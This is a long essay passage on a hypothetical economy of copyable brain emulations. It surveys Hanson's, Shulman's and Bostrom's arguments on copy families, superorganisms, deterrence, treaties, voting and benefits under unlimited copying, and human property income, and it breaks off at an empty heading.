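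Reaching full speed would also take time. Machinery is now about 1% of American output but would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and he finds the shift would take several years. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown such growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder concedes part of this. He says economists who expect slow growth may be right, but they are then predicting that full automation won't happen.

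Better production methods could shorten all these times, and emulations might find them quickly. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulated engineer can put a year of thought into a new machine tool in less than nine hours. But building the tool and running it long enough to see whether it breaks would take her as long as it takes anyone else. To reach Hanson's one month, emulated engineers would have to make factories reproduce themselves six times as fast as in Binder's most extreme case, while doing most of the testing at ordinary speed.

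## How copies of one person could act as a group

An emulation population that grew by copying would contain very few different people. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive copy families, each known by a single name, like "John". If eight billion emulations were split equally among 1,000 families, each would have eight million members, more than the population of Denmark.

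Eight million copies of the emulated lawyer could be eight million separate actors or a single one. A copy negotiating with an outsider might represent only herself, or a family of copies with a common fund and policy. If she works for a firm or state that employs many of the copies, the employer is the actor, unless the copies decide to pursue their own aims.

The law could push copies to act together. In 1994, Hanson asked which copies a court should punish when one commits a crime. He thought it workable, though perhaps not ideal, to hold all of them responsible, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost. If one copy then defrauded a client, the others would pay, so they would have a reason to police each other. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a related difficulty with AI agents, which have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. Before a court can hold anyone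 accountable for harm done by an AI, it has to work out which AI did it.

### Why copies would trust one another

At the moment of copying, an emulated lawyer knows everything about her copy that she knows about herself, including which promises she has broken and what would tempt her to break another. They also have the same politics and the same opinion of their employer. Hanson expects emulations to trust their copy family, the other copies of the same person, more than people now trust relatives or even identical twins. He therefore expects copy families to borrow money, negotiate with employers and take responsibility for debts as groups.

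Short-lived copies would also let emulations justify a decision without revealing the secrets behind it. Suppose the lawyer has read a secret file and wants a sceptical cousin from her copy family to accept a decision based on it. Each of them makes a copy, and the two copies enter a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a safe. The lawyer's copy explains the file, the cousin's copy decides whether she agrees, and the computer releases only a yes or a no before both copies end. The cousin learns whether she would have agreed, but not why. Hanson thinks rulers could reassure wary citizens in the same way.

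### What they would quarrel about

Two copies who agree about how the world should be run may still both want the same flat. If the original keeps her possessions and a copy has to start with nothing, the copy still remembers the original's painting. Their similarity doesn't resolve the conflict, since each wants the painting for herself and for the same reasons.

Copies may also become less generous to each other over time. If one gives up a holiday and spends the week at work so that another can go, only the one who went will remember enjoying it, even if both thought the arrangement was fair.

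Hanson expected some copy families to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He noted that identical twins who live together differ from each other more than twins reared apart, and thought someone with a million copies would try even harder to be different, including in her values. Her colleagues would also compete with her copy family for her loyalty. Employers might copy whole teams that work well together, and *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) predicts that emulations will base their identity less on their own personality and more on their team.

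In his blog post *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson asked readers to picture a close-knit workplace of up to a few hundred people, including married couples, with the whole group copied a hundred times. If the groups stayed synchronized, everyone could learn from what happened in the others. But if a few copies of a husband ran away, every copy of his wife would start to worry, and their marriage would become partly a relationship between all his copies and all of hers. Hanson didn't know how much of this people could tolerate, or whether they would rather never hear about the other groups.

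He expects families to protect their unity by stopping members from arguing or competing with each other, and by avoiding direct meetings. A family that needs these measures is still far from being a single mind.

### How a superorganism would win

Shulman thinks competition would produce a much more unified group. In a 2010 seminar, he compared it to social insects and to the cells of a body, which die in large numbers for the good of the whole. His paper's argument has five steps.

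The argument that copies of one person could act as a group starts with the claim that some people would accept deletion if a copy carried on. It doesn't matter whether they believe they would survive as the copy or think they would die for something worth dying for. Shulman says that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

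A group of copies can work at peak performance all the time. The operator saves an emulated lawyer when she is rested and concentrating well, runs a copy for one short task, deletes it and starts another. Suppose that she would ordinarily work eight hours a day at an average of 70% of her best rate. Her computer would produce the equivalent of 5.6 hours of her best work per day, while a computer running fresh copies around the clock would produce 24, over four times as much. (The 70% is invented, but Shulman also expects a severalfold gain on tasks that take less than an hour.) For a longer job, the operator saves her again after she has read the whole file, then starts a new copy from that state for each clause.

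The group can also experiment on its own members. It can compare teaching methods or alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the group must be willing to delete the failed copies. Some successful methods would work only on copies of the person they were developed on, which would give the group an advantage that grew with each round of experiments.

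A superorganism keeps its members' values stable through loyalty tests and regular resets. Because they share these values, members wouldn't want to sell cheap copies of a worker the group had trained at great expense. Other families of copies would need courts to prevent such sales.

Finally, the superorganism outbids everyone else. Suppose an ordinary emulated lawyer earns $2,200 a year and costs $2,000 to run, while each copy in a superorganism gets 20% more work out of the same computer and earns $2,640. The superorganism adds copies until legal fees have fallen by 10%. The ordinary lawyer now earns $1,980 and can't pay for her hardware, but each of the superorganism's copies still earns $2,376. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily become most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

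This last step applies only to emulations who depend on wages. One who owns her hardware, or has enough savings to run slowly, can survive without winning contracts. Shulman also expects countries that ban superorganisms to fall behind those that allow them, but he assumed economies that might double every few weeks. If doubling takes a year or two, as seems more likely, these countries would have much longer to negotiate or change their minds.

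### Whether deletion is death

Many people would reject the argument's first step because they would regard being deleted as dying, whatever happened to their copies. Shulman answers by citing the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not personal identity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering yesterday's lunch or carrying out last week's plan. Continuity means overlapping chains of such links, which can connect an old woman to a childhood she has forgotten.

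Parfit's best-known example is a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the traveller dies.

Shulman points out that the survey asked only about a copy who continues from the traveller, whereas superorganisms also depend on people accepting the deletion of one copy while a sibling lives on. If an operator starts a lawyer from a saved state on Monday morning, deletes her that evening, and starts another copy from the same state on Tuesday, the new copy will remember everything up to Monday morning, but nobody will remember the first copy's day. Someone with Parfit's view could regard this as no worse than forgetting a night of heavy drinking, a comparison Hanson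 made in 1994.

The comparison is reasonable for a copy that has run for a day, but poor for one that has run for ten years. A copy who has learned Portuguese and married a colleague her stored sibling has never met would lose far more than a copy deleted after a day. Parfit's view therefore supports frequent resets much better than it supports deleting copies who have had time to build their own lives.

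People may also hold the view in theory but panic when the time comes. But a funder needs only the few who don't panic, and those few have a reason to make their copies more devoted to each other. If the lawyer cares equally about two future copies, she will usually get more of what she wants when they care equally about one another. Shulman therefore expects even someone who cares only about her own future selves to want them trained to care about each other.

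Hanson largely agrees with Shulman about deletion. In *The Age of Em*, emulations are comfortable making copies who start with the workday and end or retire by the time it is over. These copies do most of the work, at half or a third of the usual cost. But he and Shulman disagree about whether the copies would need to be devoted to a common cause, and about how large a group such devotion could hold together.

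### Armies, police and a war that one side can afford

A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of a few tested emulations. Shulman imagines as many police copies as there are other residents. Police would then make up half the population, but if each officer divided her time among 20 residents, they would make up less than one-twentieth. Such a force could stop people building weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution. It could also keep a tyranny in power permanently. Dictators have always had to worry that their soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, but a dictator with a million copies of one soldier could test in advance whether they would obey.

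Shulman also considers a war between a power made up of superorganisms and one made up of individuals who each want to survive. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. For the individuals, attacking means a 90% chance of death, so they are very unlikely to do it. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter the superorganisms, which would regard the same losses as no worse than everyday deletion because they could replace the dead as they built new hardware.

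The example depends heavily on there being only two powers. A power that has lost 90% of its computers as well as its people must grow tenfold to recover, which takes five years if its economy doubles every 18 months. A third power of the same original size that stayed out of the war would be ten times as large as the winner at the start, and still ten times as large after five years if both grew at the same rate. Shulman expects the winner to rebuild with the spoils, but a strike that completely destroys an enemy leaves few factories to capture.

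Backups would make individuals and the superorganism more alike. After an attack, an individual whose saved state is safe in a bunker would face a long wait for hardware, which she may not regard as death. The superorganism still has things to lose, and a rival could target its archives or whatever its members are willing to die for. Hanson says in *The Age of Em* that emulations who needn't fear death would still fear war's destruction. Shulman's example shows that threats to kill people could stop working as a deterrent, but not that deterrence in general would fail.

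### Treaties, and a single power at the top

The same copying could make peace easier to keep. Suppose two countries agree not to develop a certain weapon, and neither trusts the other's inspectors. Shulman proposes joint teams with copies from each country's ruling family, working roughly as follows:

1. The team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering. The program's code is open, so both sides can check it.
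2. All the members see the same sensor feeds and can question or test anyone in either country.
3. Messages out of the program are short and public, so that an inspector can't hide military secrets in them.
4. Each member has a separate way to alert the world to a violation, so the others can't silence her.
5. The operator regularly returns the team to its saved states, and the inspectors forget what they saw.

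Each country trusts the team because it trusts its own copies, and can let the team in because the inspectors won't remember its secrets. Human inspectors would remember what they learned. But the country that controls the building where the hardware is kept might tamper with it or feed the sensors false images. The inspectors also have to know where to look, which could be difficult because a weapons programme run by emulations might fit in a basement.

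Superorganisms could add more countries and rules to such a treaty until they had created what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A singleton could also arise through conquest. It could be a world government that enforces a few bans and otherwise leaves people alone, or a dictatorship that controls everything.

Shulman thinks that superorganisms increase the danger of a singleton with terrible values, which might be impossible to remove, but reduce the danger of unchecked competition. Without a singleton, competition could force every group to adopt risky alterations to its members' minds as soon as a rival did, even if the alterations sometimes caused insanity or changed people's values. After enough rounds, the winners might have nothing left that earlier humans or emulations would value. In space, settlers might use almost all the resources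 they reached to travel faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

He expects superorganisms to want a singleton for these reasons, but worries that competition may have made their values quite inhuman by the time they create one. He therefore suggests that people select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations for benevolence, so that any superorganisms and singleton that follow keep more of humanity's values.

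### Hanson's doubts about scale

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that creatures who share values can coordinate better, but perhaps only slightly. He says successful systems often enforce loyalty in small groups but manage much less of it in large ones. For example, values are more unified within a brain than across a species, and within a firm than across a nation. He concludes that Shulman has shown, at most, that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's.

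Copies of one person may be easier to unify than the members of a nation because they start out the same. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* makes this case for artificial intelligence. It argues that human firms stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of workers, as office politics, monitoring and hidden information become bigger problems. If every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's aims, almost all of these costs would disappear. According to the post, there is no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy, and some countries might nationalise everything to try it.

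Emulations fit this description less well than AI designed to serve one person. The lawyer's copies share a personality, but each may want to be the chief executive. A reader of Hanson's post noted that emulations could all believe that the individual comes first, and would then gain nothing from agreeing. A superorganism needs members who put its commands above their own lives, so somebody has to find or train such people.

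Hanson also argues that people with identical aims can still coordinate badly. Two copies of the lawyer may both want a merger to go through but write clauses that contradict each other. They need a plan and someone to check it, as any two lawyers would.

His objection that resets erase what copies learn on the job is more serious, especially for a family that runs only brief copies of one central member. The copy who is best on average at shipping, tax and employment law may be worse at each than a specialist. The family could keep a separate saved state for each specialism, but those states would have had years of different experience, which the deletions were meant to prevent. Whether a family can have both skill and unity therefore depends largely on how long a job takes to learn compared with how long loyalties take to drift. If tax law takes three years to learn and the lawyer's loyalties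 hardly change in ten, her family can have both.

Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade could provide most of Shulman's gains at lower cost. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and more efficient farmers displaced others, without either group needing to be devoted to the other. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other families' copies. Once a legal system exists, applying it among one's own copies costs little.

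Outsiders would also resist very large copy families. Hanson expects favouritism within these families to be a worse problem than ordinary nepotism. If copies of the same lawyer run both a company's accounts department and its auditors, shareholders have good reason to object.

Hanson seems to be right about most of the economy. Where courts work and jobs take years to learn, a family of specialists who trade with each other should do at least as well as one that keeps resetting its members. Shulman's argument is stronger for armies, police and treaty inspection. No court can reliably enforce a contract between two hostile states, and an inspector's work is valuable mainly because her values are known and haven't changed. Superorganisms might therefore employ a large share of the world's soldiers even if they employ few of its lawyers, and that share could be enough to decide who rules.

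### What membership would leave the individual

A superorganism could own property, bargain with governments and carry out plans that take decades. A copy of the lawyer inside it might exist for only an hour, to draft an indemnity clause. She can't save money, leave for a competitor, or live long enough to change her mind about the group's aims. She probably doesn't object to this, but the group chose her partly for that reason.

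Whoever chooses which saved state to run has most of the power over a family of copies. If the family's own senior members choose, the family is an independent actor, even though most of its members are not. If a ministry chooses a state that is loyal to it, the family is not an independent actor, and its unity strengthens the ministry. A human government could in principle own the most tightly coordinated group of emulations in the world.

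A looser family could make its members more independent. If eight million lawyers each kept their own pay but put $10 a year into a common fund, it would receive $80 million annually. A copy who fell out with her firm could borrow from the fund to rent hardware while she looked for another job, and could afford to sue if the firm had treated her badly. An emulation with no family behind her might have to accept whatever the firm offered.

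## Votes, legal rights and public benefits for copyable people

An emulated lawyer could sue her firm only if she were a legal person, a category that includes companies as well as humans. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) lists some of what this status can include: suing and being sued, holding assets, making contracts and, for someone a state accepts as a national, voting. A law could give an emulation some of these rights but not others.

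*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, a fictional AI with a humanlike mind. She can't vote, own property or enter a contract on her own. Her developer looks after her when doing so is profitable, and doesn't let her form political opinions in case they anger customers. Without new laws, the emulated lawyer might have no more rights than Emma. But the lawyer would already have the original's political opinions, so nobody could stop her from forming them.

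### What an emulation can do through other people

Someone else could hold the emulated lawyer's savings and sign for her, or a company could rent hardware for her and bill her clients. The original, if she is alive, shares the emulation's outlook and already has a bank account. But if she spent the emulation's money on her own mortgage, the emulation couldn't take her to court. Nor could the emulation sue a company's human directors for misusing her money.

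The right to sue therefore matters most. It lets the lawyer safely leave her property with others without relying on their honesty, because a court will make them return it. She also needs someone who can sue on her behalf, such as another copy, because an operator who deletes her removes the person most likely to complain.

An emulation could manage for longer without a vote than without property or the right to sue. Foreign residents run businesses in countries where they can't vote, and human friends might vote as she would like. But voters can change the laws that protect her, so she would keep her property and her right to sue only as long as they allowed it.

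*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and claim compensation from humans who harm them. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. It is hard to give them the protection without the power, because the same property rights that let a digital lawyer save enough to leave a bad employer would also let her and her copies pool their savings to buy a newspaper.

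Legal personhood would bring duties too. A court can fine an emulation only if she owns something, which is one reason people have proposed letting AI systems hold assets. Threatening to punish individual members would not deter a superorganism, because its members accept deletion. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to penalise the group's aims or its creators instead. For a family of copied lawyers, fining the common fund would probably work better than imprisoning one copy.

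### Influence without votes

Emulations can use money to influence laws before they have any votes. If the eight million copies in the lawyer's family each gave a campaign $10, it would receive $80 million without any donor coming near a legal limit. Bostrom and Shulman expect campaign finance laws to need revision because these laws assume that people coordinate poorly.

An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would have 82 subjective years to respond to a 30-day public consultation, long enough to address every clause of a bill and every likely objection. Her speed wouldn't help her get a meeting with a minister, whose time would still be limited.

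In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects shifting coalitions of copy families to dominate the politics of many firms and cities. Each family would have good reason to take part, because a small change in the rules for its trade could affect millions of its members. Hanson thinks this coalition politics would make lobbying and policy changes expensive, and that emulations might try many rules to limit it.

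### Three principles that conflict

Many people believe that every adult citizen should have an equal vote, that the state should help people in need without discrimination, and that people should be free to decide how many children to have. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a society can't keep all three principles once people can copy themselves. If every copy gets an equal vote, whoever makes the most copies wins elections. If every copy can claim benefits, the state runs out of money. To prevent this, the state must treat some citizens unequally or restrict how many copies they make.

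The argument relies only on principles that most democracies already accept, at least for their own citizens. People can accept it without being utilitarians or thinking that emulations matter more than humans.

Human biology has kept the conflict small. Bostrom noted in 2004 that welfare programmes in rich countries would keep alive any number of children a couple couldn't support, and that this is affordable because most couples want few. Even the Hutterites, a religious group who reject birth control and whose women have about nine children each, take a generation to roughly quadruple their numbers. Their children also grow up before they vote, and some will disagree with their parents, whereas a copy of the lawyer is an adult from the start and shares all the lawyer's politics.

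### Illustration: outvoting 240 million humans

If a country had 240 million human voters and one million emulations with one vote each, and the number of emulations doubled every month, there would be 128 million emulations after seven months and 256 million after eight. They could then win any vote on which they agreed.

The number of emulations could double every month while there are idle computers to run them on, but that is probably too fast to last. In Hanson's growth model, the number grows almost fivefold every two years, and at that rate emulations would outnumber the human voters in just under seven years.

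A copy family could win an election in a day, without a large permanent population, if the law gave a vote to everyone who existed at some point on polling day. Suppose the family rents one million computers and runs a new copy on each one every five minutes, which gives each copy just enough time to vote. Each computer produces 288 voters in 24 hours, for a total of 288 million. If a computer costs $2,000 a year to run, as in the earlier wage examples, the family pays about $5.5 million.

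### Illustration: sharing a basic income

Now suppose the same country spends a fixed $4.8 trillion a year on a basic income, which is $20,000 for each human voter. A human needs at least $15,000 a year to live and an emulation needs $2,000. Everyone receives an equal payment, and the number of emulations again doubles every month. All the figures are invented.

| Months | Emulations | Their share of votes | Yearly payment per person |
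|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.4% | $19,900 |
| 6 | 64 million | 21% | $15,800 |
| 8 | 256 million | 52% | $9,700 |
| 10 | 1.02 billion | 81% | $3,800 |
| 12 | 4.10 billion | 94% | $1,100 |

In the seventh month, the payment falls below what a human needs, and in the twelfth it falls below what an emulation needs. Emulations have only a quarter of the votes when the payment first becomes too small for humans, but less than two months later they have a majority and may be able to decide who receives it.

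The payment itself would encourage copying. After eight months each new copy brings in $9,700 and costs $2,000, so a family could borrow, make copies who do no work, and repay the loan from the copies' benefits. Copying would remain profitable until there were about 2.2 billion emulations and the payment had fallen to $2,000. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that a guaranteed minimum income for uploads who could copy without limit would very quickly go bankrupt, even with extremely fast economic growth.

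If the economy doubled every month along with the population, the government could pay everyone well. But in Hanson's growth model, income per emulation falls along with hardware prices. An equal share of the budget would therefore still support an emulation, but would soon be too little for a human, whose food doesn't get cheaper at the same rate.

### Paying people according to need

Unequal payments can be fair. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates unfairly against everyone else. By the same reasoning, a government could pay humans more than emulations because humans need more to survive.

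This is a good reply to the charge of discrimination, but the budget would still soon be too small. Giving every human $15,000 would use $3.6 trillion and leave enough to give $2,000 each to 600 million emulations. Their number would pass 600 million in the tenth month. Paying by need would therefore protect humans for about three months longer than equal payments, and after that the government would have to deny somebody payment.

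A public benefits program might exclude humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A government that wanted to support as many years of life as possible with its money would then spend all of it on digital minds.

The same critic says that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would be so cheap to maintain. If an emulation also cost $15,000 a year, making copies to collect benefits would stop being profitable at about 80 million emulations, at which point everyone would still receive enough to live on. The danger to humans in the example therefore comes from the difference in living costs as well as from the copying.

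In *Em Redistribution*, Hanson adds that if humans and emulations shared an ordinary system of redistribution, money would flow from humans to emulations, because a typical emulation would have less money than the poorest humans. Much of it would also go to the descendants of successful people, because funders copy successful people most. A system that allowed for humans' higher costs might pressure humans who need aid to become emulations. In the example, the treasury would save $13,000 a year for each human who agreed. Many people would say that the state was paying poor people to die if scanning still destroyed the brain.

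### Why emulations are the hardest case

Voters could avoid the problems that copying creates by reserving votes and benefits for biological humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider several defences of this. States already help their own citizens more than poorer foreigners, and many people think a community may favour its own members. But emulations might work as administrators, advisers and assistants, which would make them more a part of the community than a stranger on another continent. An emulation of a citizen would also remember being one, and if the scan destroyed the original brain, nobody else could hold that citizenship.

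Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and propose testing any arrangement against two principles that Bostrom had published earlier with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky:

- **Substrate non-discrimination.** Two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon.
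- **Ontogeny non-discrimination.** Two such beings also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence, for example by birth or by copying.

Neither principle does much to protect a designed AI whose mind is very unlike a human's. Shulman and Bostrom say that some digital minds could differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and that treating such a mind differently from a human need not be unfair. They say this justification doesn't apply to whole brain emulations. If the emulated lawyer thinks and feels as the original does, the only remaining differences between them are ones the principles rule out as grounds for unequal treatment.

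She may still have trouble proving that she feels anything. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the substrate principle is misnamed, since it protects only conscious minds. Someone who believes that consciousness requires living neurons could accept the principle and still deny an emulation any rights. Caplan, who thinks emulations wouldn't really be conscious, could do the same. The objection seems correct, so a legislature could adopt both principles without settling the main dispute, which is whether emulations are conscious.

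Another critic thinks the vocabulary of rights is too human. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* imagines a campaign that trains an AI to post political arguments, and suggests that silencing the AI might feel to it more like suffocation than censorship. On this view, "freedom of speech" describes the problem poorly, and the people who choose a mind's motives should worry about what they are making it want. One of the two philosophers replied that analogies with humans probably work badly here, but that reasoning from first principles might work just as badly. The criticism is much weaker for emulations, because nobody designed the lawyer's wish to speak, own things and stay alive, and the vocabulary of rights developed around people with the same wishes.

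### Equal status, different rules

People with the same moral status don't always have a claim to the same treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a doctor who can save only one of two patients and chooses the younger because that patient has more life to gain. Parents may also do more for their own children than for others. These differences in treatment depend on people's needs or relationships, and don't imply that anyone matters less.

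Differences in what people can do may also justify different rules. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could put garden waste into a machine and take out a baby every few minutes. At one every five minutes, a couple could have about 105,000 children a year. Societies would surely limit this, because otherwise a few such couples would bankrupt the welfare system. If humans could produce exact adult duplicates of themselves, societies would presumably change their constitutions so that nobody could win an election by duplicating themselves.

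A useful test of whether a rule for emulations is fair is whether people would accept it for biological humans in the same position. A law barring emulations from voting fails, because nobody would accept such a law for biological humans with the same minds. A law against gaining votes by copying oneself passes, since it would apply equally to a human with a duplicating machine. A rule that passes this test can still be hard to enforce or cruel to the copies.

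### Letting copies share one vote

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of herself might have to share her voting power with them. If someone made three copies, each of the four would have a quarter of a vote. In *Ideas wanted*, an online call by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for suggestions, a reader liked this idea because copying would not change the balance of opinion, which would shift only when somebody changed her mind.

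Giving each copy family one vote would disadvantage copies who have become different people. In Hanson's world of 1,000 large copy families, eight billion emulations would have 1,000 votes between them, against 240 million for the humans in the example. A copy who has spent ten years in another city, with a husband and opinions of her own, would have one eight-millionth of a vote. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) discusses this problem using an imaginary being who can divide and merge at will. If each part gets a full share of votes and benefits, the being divides whenever that is profitable. If the parts split one share, those who want to stay separate are poor and underrepresented, and merging back together might resemble a death sentence.

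Hanson assumes that emulations can't merge, so copies couldn't recombine their divided votes or benefits that way. Giving each of a hundred copies a hundredth of a vote would be unjust, but dividing a subsistence payment the same way would be much worse, because no copy would receive enough to keep running.

It is also unclear whose vote the copies should share. If the law firm orders a thousand copies, the firm is their creator in the ordinary sense, but it has no vote to share. If they share the original's vote instead, she loses nearly all her political power because of a decision she may have had no part in. A pirate could disenfranchise a political opponent by stealing her saved state and copying it.

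### Making new copies wait

Another reader of *Ideas wanted* suggested giving copies a vote after a waiting period, as societies do with children. This would stop a family from creating 288 million voters on polling day. Critics replied that copies could deliberately avoid diverging from one another. A government that required copies to think differently before voting would come close to choosing the election result itself.

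Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a waiting period for voting runs in subjective or calendar time. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation lives through 18 subjective years in less than a week, so a subjective wait would hardly slow anyone down. Eighteen calendar years would feel like 18,000 years to the same emulation. A wait of one or two calendar years might be a tolerable compromise, but it would only delay a majority that keeps growing.

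Any rule that counts voters must also decide which emulations it treats as existing. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that "one person, one vote" presupposes separate, countable people, and that an AI able to copy itself and merge with other systems may not contain a clear number of persons. Emulations who can't merge are easier to count, but one might save her state every five minutes, and the rule must settle whether each saved state is a voter. If saved states don't count because they aren't running, a paused emulation doesn't count either, so her firm could take away her vote by pausing her on polling day.

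### Bonds and quotas

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might have to post a bond before creating offspring, large enough to meet the offspring's needs. At 5% interest, a $40,000 bond would cover the lawyer's running costs of $2,000 a year indefinitely. If she supports herself, whoever posted the bond keeps the interest and has lost little. If she can't find work, the bond covers her costs instead of the taxpayer.

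The bond would stop families from making copies to collect benefits. It would do much less to protect elections, because a rich faction could post bonds for as many voters as it could afford. A poor emulation who wanted a copy of her own would also have to depend on a firm or lender, since the $40,000 bond is ten times the price of the computer. The bond is therefore a good answer to the basic-income problem, but votes should have a separate rule.

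A quota on new copies would deal with both problems. If the government issued permits for two million copies a year, the one million emulations in the example would need about 120 years to outnumber the human voters. But the quota would limit emulations' reproductive freedom, and somebody would have to decide who gets the permits. Emulations who can vote might also try to raise the quota, so it would need constitutional protection from the start.

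Enforcement is the bigger difficulty. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* compared permits to copyright, which people break all the time, and expected either a huge population of unlicensed copies without votes or, if every copy had full rights, brutal government suppression of illegal copying. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor even privately owned computers, partly to protect the minds inside them. People who dislike that much surveillance have a reason to prefer bonds and waiting periods, which reduce the gain from making a hidden copy.

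### Copies made illegally

Bostrom and Shulman think the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if their minds are just like those of other citizens. Otherwise a faction could break the law, pay the fine and keep the votes. They give this as an example of a practical reason to treat beings of equal moral status differently.

The obvious objection is that the copy has done nothing wrong. She remembers voting in every election since she was 18. Taking away all her rights would also encourage the crime, because her creator would gain a worker who can't go to court. A better law would take away only her vote, preferably for a fixed period, and leave her the right to own property, refuse work and sue.

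One proposal in *Ideas wanted* would punish the creator of an illegal copy by transferring the creator's property and legal rights to the copy. This would deter a human, but it might not deter an emulation who cares equally about both copies and doesn't mind which of them keeps the property. Another reader asked what would happen with 100 illegal copies, each of whom would inherit a hundredth of the creator's property and vote. If the creator is a firm, confiscating its profits and making it support the copies would probably work better.

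Reliable records would make any of these rules easier to apply. Hanson expects emulations to want trustworthy records of their copying history. Election officials could use these records to check when a copy was made and whether the copying was licensed. However, anyone making unlicensed copies would have an equally strong reason to forge them.

### Hanson's votes and cities

Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly, but that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have 1,000 votes, and one at a thousandth of human speed would have a thousandth of a vote. Because running costs are roughly proportional to speed, a family couldn't gain votes by dividing the same hardware among many slow copies. The scheme would require checking every emulation's speed, which Hanson says would take intrusive monitoring.

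Weighting votes by speed solves the problem of slow copies by tying political power to hardware, which costs money. A reader of *Ideas wanted* observed that this roughly means more power for the rich. It would also be very bad for humans, because one million emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have a billion votes, or 81% of the total in the example, even if none of them had made a copy. The best argument for speed-weighting is that a four-year government lasts 4,000 subjective years for such an emulation, but that government's decisions might also determine whether humans can afford food.

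Hanson also expects emulations to try choosing juries of voters at random and selling votes and citizenship. Juries wouldn't solve the copying problem, since a family of copies that made up half the population would fill about half the seats. Selling citizenship would work rather like requiring a bond, except that the city would keep the money.

Hanson is more interested in ways of governing that rely less on voting. In a decision market, people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy and on what will happen if it doesn't, and the prices guide the choice. A city might commit to whichever policy has the highest market forecast for profit or long-term influence. In *Em City By Combo Auction*, he proposes replacing central planning with auctions in which bidders describe the whole package they want. An operator could bid for a space of a certain shape, with a given amount of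 cooling, limits on vibration and a short signalling distance to particular neighbours. The auction would find a combination of bids that fit together, and the revenue would help pay for utilities and repay the city's investors.

Such an auction might allocate cooling pipes better than an elected planning committee would, but it doesn't settle what the city should aim for or whose interests count. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* made the same point about using prediction markets to choose policies: people would still have to vote on the policies' goals. If the city aims for profit, its owners decide instead of voters, and an emulation who rents her hardware there has about as much say as a tenant has over her landlord's investments.

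## Whether humans would keep their property and safety

Biological humans might well own such a city. When the first emulation starts work, humans will own all the land, factories, patents and computers, and anyone who wants to build an emulation economy will have to buy, rent or borrow from them. This is why Hanson is hopeful for humans. They would lose their wages, because emulations would do the same work for less, but income from their property could more than make up for the loss.

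Hanson's 1994 essay says a human could stop working and still get richer every year under two conditions. Most humans would need to own a broad mix of property, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and emulations would need to spend a large part of their wages on repaying those loans. At Econlib (2011), Caplan summed up the result as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon expected people to grow richer as their numbers rose, while Thomas Malthus expected population growth to keep most people near subsistence.

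### A household with wages and a household with shares

Suppose two households each earn and spend $60,000 a year, then lose all their wages. One has $20,000 in a fund that owns a share of the whole economy, and the other has $600,000 in the same fund. The economy doubles every 18 months, as in the main version of Hanson's growth model, and the fund grows at the same rate. Both households keep spending $60,000 a year. The table adds two households with savings between these amounts.

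| Savings when wages stop | What happens to them |
|---:|---|
| $20,000 | Gone in four months |
| $100,000 | Gone in just over three years |
| $130,000 | Stay about level |
| $600,000 | Grow to $7.7 million in six years |

Fast growth lowers the amount of wealth a household needs to live off its investments. To spend $60,000 a year indefinitely, a household would need $1.2 million at a 5% return, but only $130,000 at the returns assumed here. A household that starts with slightly less and spends the same amount will still eventually run out of money.

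The fund might not grow as fast as the economy. Hanson expects asset values to double about as fast as the economy, but much of the growth would come from new firms. Emulations could found some of those firms and keep the shares. Owners' savings also grow more slowly than the economy if they spend part of their returns. After six years, the richer household has almost 13 times its original savings, but its share of the economy has shrunk by a fifth.

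Rent could be a problem too. A reader of Caplan's 2011 post pointed out that humans need a lot of land for housing even if food can be made without farms, and expected rents to rise enormously. In Hanson's scenario, emulations crowd into a few dense cities and want little from the rest of the Earth beyond energy, raw materials and cooling. But they would want a lot of energy, and if solar panels on a field would earn more than a house there, a tenant would have to outbid the power company for the land.

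### Who would be left out

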